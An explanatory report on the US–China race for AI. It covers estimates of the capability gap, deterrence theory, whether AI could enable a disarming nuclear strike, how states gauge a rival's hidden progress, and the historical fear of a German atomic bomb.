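# Arms race dynamics when a rival power may hold a decisive AI advantage

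## The US–China AI rivalry and the basic terms of deterrence

The United States and China, both nuclear-armed, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the contest as a matter of national power. Each bases its effort partly on its beliefs about the other's, and those beliefs may be wrong. The danger grows when one government suspects that its rival has, or will soon have, a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. Analysts disagree about whether AI could give any state such a lead, but a government can act on its fear of one even while the question is unsettled.

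An intelligence service might report to its head of government that a laboratory in the rival country has trained a model far stronger than any on sale. The service would be inferring this from electricity use and a few intercepted messages, and nobody outside the laboratory could examine the model. Each month of waiting may reduce the government's ability to resist if the report is right, but a hasty response could bring on the conflict that the leader fears if it is wrong.

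### The state of play in December 2026

American companies sell the strongest AI models available to the public. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier, the most capable models at any given time, as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers, from the specialist firm DeepSeek to the food-delivery company Meituan, and they make the best open-weight models. They publish these models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the models. The American frontier companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models.

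Estimates of how far China trails the US in AI depend on who measures the gap and how. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index, finds that American developers have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. Yet Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. Mozilla gave the same figure for Chinese open-weight models in a report covered by Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also open-weight, so estimates for similar models can differ by a factor of two. The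 trend is also unclear. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months and listed US export controls among the causes.

Top American and Chinese models get nearly the same test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put them 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an article in the state newspaper (China Daily, 2026), gave a figure of around 3%, the lowest on record. A model can trail by a few points and still be several months behind, because strong models score close together on a test that most of them pass. An average can also hide large differences in the abilities that would matter in a conflict. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) reported a score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, a model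 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Even that comparison is rough, because CAISI based its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than the others.

The clearest American lead is in compute, the advanced chips on which developers train and run models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter export controls. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese firms are looking for ways around the shortage, and Gul reports that Meituan trained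 its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

All these comparisons cover models that outsiders can test, but the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Later that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gained unusual access to Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its broadest conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. A foreign government relying on the public record will therefore learn less than METR did.

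Frontier models are also improving fast. METR measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that doubling rate, a seven-month lag would let the leader's models handle tasks almost four times as long (2 to the power 7/3.6 is about 3.8), and a 14-month lag about fifteen times as long. These ratios are rough because they assume that Chinese models follow the same curve some months later.

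The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more basically that performance on benchmarks is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary work. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own results also show weak judgement. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows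 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A state could therefore hold a commanding lead in finding software flaws and a much smaller one in planning a campaign.

AI's contribution to AI research may widen the gap further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities have advanced roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explains most of the speed-up. When progress accelerates, a rival that stays the same number of months behind falls further behind in ability.

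Such a trend might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, or to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. (The Trump administration uses "SI" for advanced AI in general.) Many of the fears about a sudden lead come from the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which do the same again, each round faster than the last. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents, but they stress that the course of the technology is highly uncertain. Sceptics answer that even brilliant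 ideas must go through procurement, production and use.

### How far the Cold War comparison goes

The term "new cold war" refers to a long rivalry between two nuclear-armed powers with opposed political systems, each seeking influence across the world while avoiding direct war with the other. A paper published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2026), which advises the US Congress, places AI at the centre of such a rivalry, as a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. As in the US–Soviet rivalry, each side has to plan against a secretive opponent, and neither can disarm the other by conventional means. But the two rivalries also differ in several ways that affect how a government would respond if it feared that its rival had a lead in AI.

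In the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments built and owned their warheads and knew how many they had. Private companies build frontier AI, mostly with private money. Private AI investment in the United States is $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford index. In 2024 the USCC recommended that Washington start a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI, which would have brought AI development closer to the nuclear model. As things stand, a president may learn of a breakthrough at an American company only when the company chooses to report it. Tracking AI development in China is no easier. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Gul argues that the large number of Chinese developers leaves more room for strategic surprise.

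Unlike a nuclear warhead, AI is also general-purpose. The same model can write a company's software and search an enemy's network for weaknesses. Anthropic says that China's military already buys commercial Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Civilian progress therefore adds to military potential, whether or not anyone intends it to. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way analysts once counted planes and missiles, so two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead.

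Unlike the American and Soviet economies, which had little to do with each other, the American and Chinese economies depend on each other, even in AI. Chinese laboratories want American chips, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge". Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Some customers also use the rival country's AI models. Within a year of launching its first MiMo models, the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, according to Gul. Such ties give each government ways to hurt the other without using force, as Washington already does by restricting chip exports. They also make a clean separation into two blocs expensive.

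"Race" is an imperfect word for this rivalry. Anthropic wants the United States to stay ahead, but it expects a continuing contest for advantage that neither side wins for good. A government that believes permanent victory is possible has much more reason to panic when it falls behind.

### Deterrence and the two kinds of early attack

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by convincing it that acting would bring too much harm on itself or be too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers it rests on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. Let G be what a state expects to gain by attacking, C the damage that retaliation would do to it, and q the probability that the retaliation arrives, which depends on the weapons surviving. Restraint looks better as long as q × C is larger than G. C is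 so large in a nuclear war that even a modest q is enough to deter. Much of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons concerns q, since a system that could find hidden submarines or stop incoming missiles would push it towards zero.

A state may also expect to suffer a loss, L, if it holds back. Attack becomes tempting once G + L exceeds q × C, so a frightened state may attack even when it expects to gain nothing, to avoid something worse. Governments don't work with numbers like these, but the inequality distinguishes attacks made for gain from attacks made out of fear, which people often confuse.

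A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, so L comes from the future balance of power and the attacker can choose when to strike. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear weapon. Iraq had none at the time and was not about to attack. A pre-emptive attack rests on the belief that the enemy is about to strike, so L is the damage expected from that strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. Israel's leaders justified it by the danger of an Egyptian attack, although historians still argue over how close Egypt was to attacking.

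A government that suspects its rival leads in AI would first have a motive for preventive attack, because the rival's strength would grow over months or years. If the government concluded that the rival was about to use its new system, it might also see a case for pre-emption, and it would have much less time to check the evidence.

States can reach this point without any of them wanting war. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and prompt a response. The release of Mythos Preview is a small example. The developers of Firefox were among the partners who received it, and they used it defensively, fixing more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Yet Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to a swordsman facing "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The analyst had good reason for alarm, because a model that can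 find flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit, and an outsider cannot tell which use its owners intend.

### Responses to a feared lead

A government that fears its rival is pulling ahead can speed up its own work by funding laboratories, securing chips and electricity, or lifting rules that slow developers down. It can also use export controls to hold the rival back at the same time. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" expresses the reasoning plainly. Governments can easily choose to speed up on thin evidence because doing so requires no proof that the rival is ahead. But speeding up takes time, so a crash programme is of little use against a system that already exists.

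A state could try to remove a rival's lead by attacking or sabotaging its AI programme, with anything from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to missile strikes on data centres. The attacker would need to know where the programme is and whether the damage would end it or only delay it. Rendall and colleagues doubt it would know either if both states were nuclear powers. But they do not rule out that a state would run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the alternative were a rival's decisive advantage.

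The remaining response is to seek reassurance through talks, disclosure, inspection or limits that each side can check. Washington and Beijing have talked about AI on and off since 2023, and their leaders did so again in the autumn of 2026. Reassurance has to address two doubts. The first is that the rival may be hiding a system now, and to prove otherwise it would have to open the laboratories it most wants to protect. The second, which strategists call the commitment problem, is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit the strength it will have later, even if its promises today are sincere.

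Governments usually combine these responses, but each affects the others. A state that speeds up its AI development while negotiating gives its rival reason to doubt its good faith. A state that discovers sabotage may move its programme underground, which would make its rival's next intelligence estimate less certain.

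## What would count as a decisive AI advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND Corporation study by Sytsma (2026), starts from that definition. The definition is demanding because some of the rivals the leader must dominate have nuclear weapons. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* therefore restates it in military terms, requiring that the leader be able to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The United States would not meet this test if it could disarm China but not Russia.

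Most reported leads in AI, including America's over China, are far smaller than a decisive advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how "a marginal advantage on a frontier model" is supposed to become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

A large economic lead is not decisive either. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters that Russians would risk a nuclear war over. The same is true of ordinary military superiority. James Fearon, a political scientist, gives the example of North Korea in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The United States has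 thousands more warheads than North Korea and 14 times as many people, but it can't safely invade, and pressure has not stopped the North's nuclear programme. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear confrontation to an auction in which the two sides bid by running risks, so a weak state that cares more can outbid a strong one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the same distinction. It uses "subnuclear dominance" for an AI-enabled lead that lets a state subdue its adversaries in most contests while nuclear deterrence survives. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy, and only this kind of lead meets Bostrom's test.

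### From faster research to better weapons

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence would gain such a monopoly. The doctrine assumes that AI progress accelerates itself, so that a lead of months becomes a large gap in ability, that this gap yields new military capability, and that the new capability defeats nuclear retaliation. It also assumes that the winning state can control what it has built, which many people who expect superintelligence doubt.

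The case for self-acceleration is that human researchers are scarce and AI systems are easy to copy, so once AI does most of the work of AI research, the number of experts no longer limits progress. Chips and electricity might, but Amadori and colleagues note that AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. Suppose a state's AI capability, A, improves at a rate of k × A^r, where k is a constant and r measures how strongly existing capability feeds back into research. If r is 1, a rival that stays six months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. If r is above 1, that fraction keeps shrinking. If r is below 1, because discoveries get harder faster than the AI researchers get better, the fraction rises toward 1 even though the rival stays six months behind.

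The recent speed-up that METR attributes mostly to AI's own work suggests that r is above 1 at present, but not how long that will last. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how it performs on open-ended ones. AI research contains both kinds of task. It is easy to verify that a program runs faster, but not that a line of research deserves a year's computing power. The slower kind of work could limit how fast the research advances overall.

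Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for the rest of the chain in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, adds that the transition could happen before people recognise it.

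A lead like this lasts only if the rival can't copy it, and Aschenbrenner himself thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the trained model and begin its own intelligence explosion. He also thought the leader might have to pause for about six months partway through to make sure its systems were safe, which would use up most of a seven- or eight-month lead.

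Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how a lead in AI could become a military advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in sensors, guided munitions and aircraft. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner argues that if billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might give as large an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. The possible results they list include a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure in a single attack and a "fog of war machine" that gives an enemy a false picture of events.

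The comparison leaves out the decades of manufacture, training and exercises behind the coalition's weapons, whereas a superintelligence would begin with designs. Fearon observes that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms produces a force that can fight only after factories have built the drones and an army has made thousands of small decisions. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that intelligence helps as much in war as people in AI tend to expect. Competent enemies make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Germany famously outwitted France in 1940, but its plan was a gamble, since French and British forces could have cut off the attacking army had they understood the plan sooner. An AI might find the best available gamble, but it would still be a gamble. In Ukraine, each side has countered the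 other's drones with jamming and simple netting.

These objections are strong against an instant advantage but weaker against a lead that lasts for years, since the leader could use that time to build the factories and train the forces. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War provides no evidence about whether a military advantage would be decisive against a nuclear-armed rival.

### Ways to defeat nuclear retaliation

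Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could escape retaliation in three ways. It could destroy the enemy's weapons before they launch (a "splendid first strike"), cut the links between the enemy's leaders and their weapons, or shoot down the missiles in flight. An attacker would probably combine all three.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and since seawater blocks radar, searchers depend mainly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. AI might detect them by combining signals too faint for people to notice, such as distant noise, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can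 Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a dense network of radar satellites that could spot the wakes and laser satellites that could see as far as 200 metres down.

Pimpale acknowledges that the radar works only in certain conditions and on moving submarines, that the lasers need clear weather, and that both give glimpses rather than a continuous track. Following a submarine between glimpses would take large numbers of underwater drones, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most such drones have little endurance and can't communicate secretly over long distances. The defender can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could even hide some of their submarines inland, in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

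History gives some support to the idea that one side can have a real advantage for years before the other catches up. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy all the submarines at once.

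Mobile launchers look more exposed. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can read, and an AI system could learn to recognize China's launchers from the many pictures of them on parade in Beijing. In most published models the attacker saturates the suspected area with nuclear warheads, so an AI that narrows the area reduces the number of warheads needed, even if it can't locate each truck exactly. Crews have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but radar satellites see through both, so crews would need other methods, such as netting over roads, faster trucks and decoys. Nine convincing decoys for every launcher would give the attacker ten times as many targets, and a country can build them without advanced AI.

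Missile defence has to stop any missiles that survive a first strike. An intercontinental missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in under 30 minutes, often surrounded by decoys. Aschenbrenner is encouraged that Israel and its allies stopped "99%" of a large Iranian barrage. He expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Winter-Levy answers that protecting a small country from short-range rockets is much easier than protecting a continent. American planners have discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

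Pimpale makes the most careful argument that AI could change this. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out a weapon the other side buys. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that cost is engineering and paperwork, and says it would make sense to keep building interceptors at $100,000 each.

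A tenfold cut in costs isn't quite enough, because it brings a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the attacker can still add cheap decoys. Reaching $100,000 takes a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. At the two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and overheads make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale gives grounds for expecting some of it, since a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars of components. These figures are illustrative and don't refute the argument, but they show how far costs must fall before defence becomes cheaper than attack.

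An attacker could also target the command system rather than the weapons. In the United States, this consists of more than 150 separate systems of satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI would be used for cyberattack, which Winter-Levy considers both the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. Fearon replies that governments can air-gap these networks, keeping them physically disconnected from any others, and back up encrypted radio orders with printed tables of random codes. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that the weapons are simple, old and not networked, so nobody can hack them directly.

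Cutting the links might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger a launch if its leaders were dead. Fearon concedes that an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command would get around an air gap. He has no answer to this, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

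A state can prepare a cyberattack without the visible construction that the other methods require. Satellite networks, drone fleets and interceptors take years to build, and rivals can watch the work and respond. A government that looked only for construction could miss the one threat that a sudden lead in AI might produce in months.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly, and a high chance of destroying each warhead is not enough. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the chance of destroying each warhead is 99.9%, the chance that none survives rises to about 82%.

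Missile defence is one way to move between those two figures. If the strike destroys 99% of the warheads and the defences stop 90% of the rest, each original warhead has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through. The attacker then has an 18% chance of losing at least one city if the enemy fires everything it has left. To reduce that risk to 5%, the attacker would need to cut each warhead's chance of getting through to about one in 3,900.

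It would also need to know that it had achieved this, which is Fearon's main argument. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work together on the first attempt, with no rehearsal, while the enemy tried to confuse them. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. An attacker has none under real conditions. Simulations can only reproduce what their makers know, so they leave out the enemy's secrets. Cyberweapons have the same problem, because a test on the real network could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asks whether the president would believe an AI system that reported it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty.

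If the warheads share a weakness, the attacker's success can depend mostly on exploiting it rather than on destroying each warhead separately. For example, a flaw in the command software might let the attacker disable all 200 at once, with a 90% chance that the exploit works. If it fails, the attacker falls back on the strike that destroys each warhead with probability 0.99. The chance that no warhead survives then rises from 13% to about 91% (90% plus a tenth of 13%).

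Shared weaknesses can be physical or legal as well. One submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so a country that kept its whole force on a single boat would depend on that boat staying hidden. Goldstein and Salib point to the American president's sole authority to order a launch, so one assassination could delay retaliation. Governments can remove such weaknesses by using different software, radio frequencies and launch platforms, or by letting more people give the order, though spreading launch authority also makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

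An attacker's forces have shared weaknesses too. If one AI model does all the targeting, a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere, and the attacker could face most of the arsenal instead of two warheads.

Fearon's last reply is that missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate state could smuggle small devices into its enemy's cities in advance, along drug traffickers' routes. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

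These arguments suggest that a reliable disarming strike is unlikely against a large and varied arsenal whose owner has time to adapt. The weak point is the assumption that the owner will have time, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast AI take-off "could really change the calculus". Fearon offers several of his conclusions as guesses, and he expects states to respond to any erosion of their deterrents by building more weapons and adopting riskier launch procedures. A rival could act rashly because it believes in an advantage that does not exist, and the fear of a first strike would be greatest in a crisis.

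### Slower routes through growth and adoption

A state might become dominant by growing faster than its rivals, without a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI turns capital into labour, so a country's economic power would depend on how many advanced chips it has and how capable the AI running on them is. Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible once robots can do physical work.

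Sytsma models this possibility as a "decisive economic advantage", an early lead that compounds until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, including gaps in the quality of their AI and in how widely they use it. Better AI encourages wider use. Wider use produces experience and data that improve the AI, and it earns money for more hardware. The follower counters this by copying the leader and investing.

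With plentiful hardware, and leaving out some constant terms, the core of the model comes down to two lines:

change in quality gap = −a × (quality gap) + β × (use gap)

change in use gap = ρ × (quality gap) − d × (use gap)

Here a and d are the speeds at which each gap would close by itself, while β and ρ measure how much each gap feeds the other. Both gaps close if a × d is larger than β × ρ, and both widen if it is smaller. To illustrate with made-up values, suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year by itself. Two equal gaps would then still shrink by about 10% a year if β and ρ were both 0.1, but would grow by about 10% a year if both were 0.3. Neither outcome requires an intelligence explosion, and a modest difference in the strength of the feedback decides whether the follower catches up or falls further and further behind.

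Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over wide ranges of assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment eroded the early lead, while in others a small lead compounded into extreme dominance. The main version of the model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can deploy it reliably, so it describes what could happen under favourable conditions but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

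Even extreme economic dominance might not be decisive in Bostrom's sense. If two economies start at equal size and one grows at 30% a year while the other grows at 5%, the first will be about eight and a half times as large after ten years. That is a smaller ratio than the one between the United States and Russia today. The richer state would still have to turn its wealth into something that defeats nuclear retaliation. Even without that, it could gain a great deal. Goldstein and Salib think a state with a monopoly on AGI could fight and win proxy wars almost at will, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over, say, the South China Sea. On their account, if the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. Victory in such wars also has limits. Weisiger notes that a lack of military strength was not why the United States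 failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq.

CNAS's August 2026 report *Superpowers and AGI* examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Talk of a race makes it easy to overlook that a state could build the best system and still fall behind a rival that made better use of a slightly worse one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would expect that kind of result. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities themselves. An army has to rewrite its doctrine and retrain its officers, and a ministry has to choose which decisions to trust to a machine. If they are right, a laboratory's lead of several months would usually shrink or disappear before it became usable power,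 and a rival would have longer to respond than the pace of model releases suggests. Their argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a small team with a strong model and a list of targets could do serious damage without waiting for the rest of the government to change.

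## How states judge a rival's hidden lead

A small team with a strong model gives outsiders little to look at. The chips, buildings and power lines behind the model are harder to hide, so a government usually starts with those when it tries to work out how advanced its rival's model is.

### What outsiders can and cannot see

Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, note that the data centres are so large and give off so much heat that a state cannot easily put them underground. Satellites can photograph them and their electricity connections. Trade records show roughly how many chips a country has bought, excluding smuggled ones. A well-known researcher who suddenly stops publishing may have joined a secret project. Anyone can test a published model, and spies may steal documents about the next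 one.

Analysts can estimate how many AI chips a data centre can run from the power it draws. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so a data centre drawing 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 of them. But an analyst who knows this still doesn't know how many of the chips are training a new model and how many are answering customers' questions, or how good the training methods are. If anywhere from 20% to 60% of the chips could be training, and the methods could be anything from ordinary to three times as efficient, the useful computing power is uncertain by a factor of nine (0.6 × 3 against 0.2 × 1), even if the chip count is exact.

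The AI advances a government most wants to know about often leave no trace that a satellite could detect. An unreleased model is a file on a server, and an algorithmic advance may exist only in a few researchers' notes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues that military use is hard to spot because general-purpose AI lacks the separate, observable infrastructure of a nuclear programme.

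The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) responds to the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance and so must see the bid coming. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter just as much. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence service has understood them. The work is spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. Spying on a rival to monitor its progress also looks much like spying to steal its secrets, so closer monitoring can itself raise tensions.

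A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. In one of Arnold's examples, the US government sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and the government does nothing until it is too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, not just under their proposal. That may be right, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to see. They also argue that lax security at most laboratories lets well-resourced states get at their information, and that most projections allow months or years between the full automation of AI research and superintelligence, which would give a rival time to notice. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial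 superintelligence), likewise expects China to be able to follow American work through espionage, and thinks a sudden leap would be surprising given how steady progress has been. Delaney adds that forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than tracking its development.

Lax laboratory security is more likely to reveal an American lead to Beijing than a Chinese lead to Washington. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, although Chinese companies partly offset this by publishing so many of their models. The country that is behind may therefore know more about its rival's progress than the leader does, and the leader worries about what it can't see.

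Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not those beliefs are correct. The US government formed strong beliefs about its enemies' secret weapons several times in the 1940s and 1950s, and historians can now compare those beliefs with the weapons those enemies actually had.

### The feared German bomb

Several of the scientists who first warned Washington about an atomic bomb had fled fascist Europe, and they had reason to think Germany was ahead. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, Germany began formal uranium research in April 1939, and in 1940 its armies captured uranium in Belgium and the world's largest heavy-water plant in Norway.

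American fears peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory central to the plutonium work, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German programme and had assumed that the Germans were as well informed as his own side and had drawn the same conclusions. Wellerstein thinks the fear was sincere but also self-serving, since Compton wanted the American programme to move faster. The science administrator James Conant also relied on this fear. According to the Nuclear Museum, German competition was the main argument for an all-out effort, and the evidence included a British report that the Germans had seized a ton of heavy water.

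The result was the Manhattan Project, which cost $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) put the budget of the German nuclear programme at about 10 million marks. That was $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, or one five-hundredth of the American figure. In 1942, just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too long and cost too much. Compton had worried about a German bomb, but Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. They think it might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun in earnest by about mid-1940.

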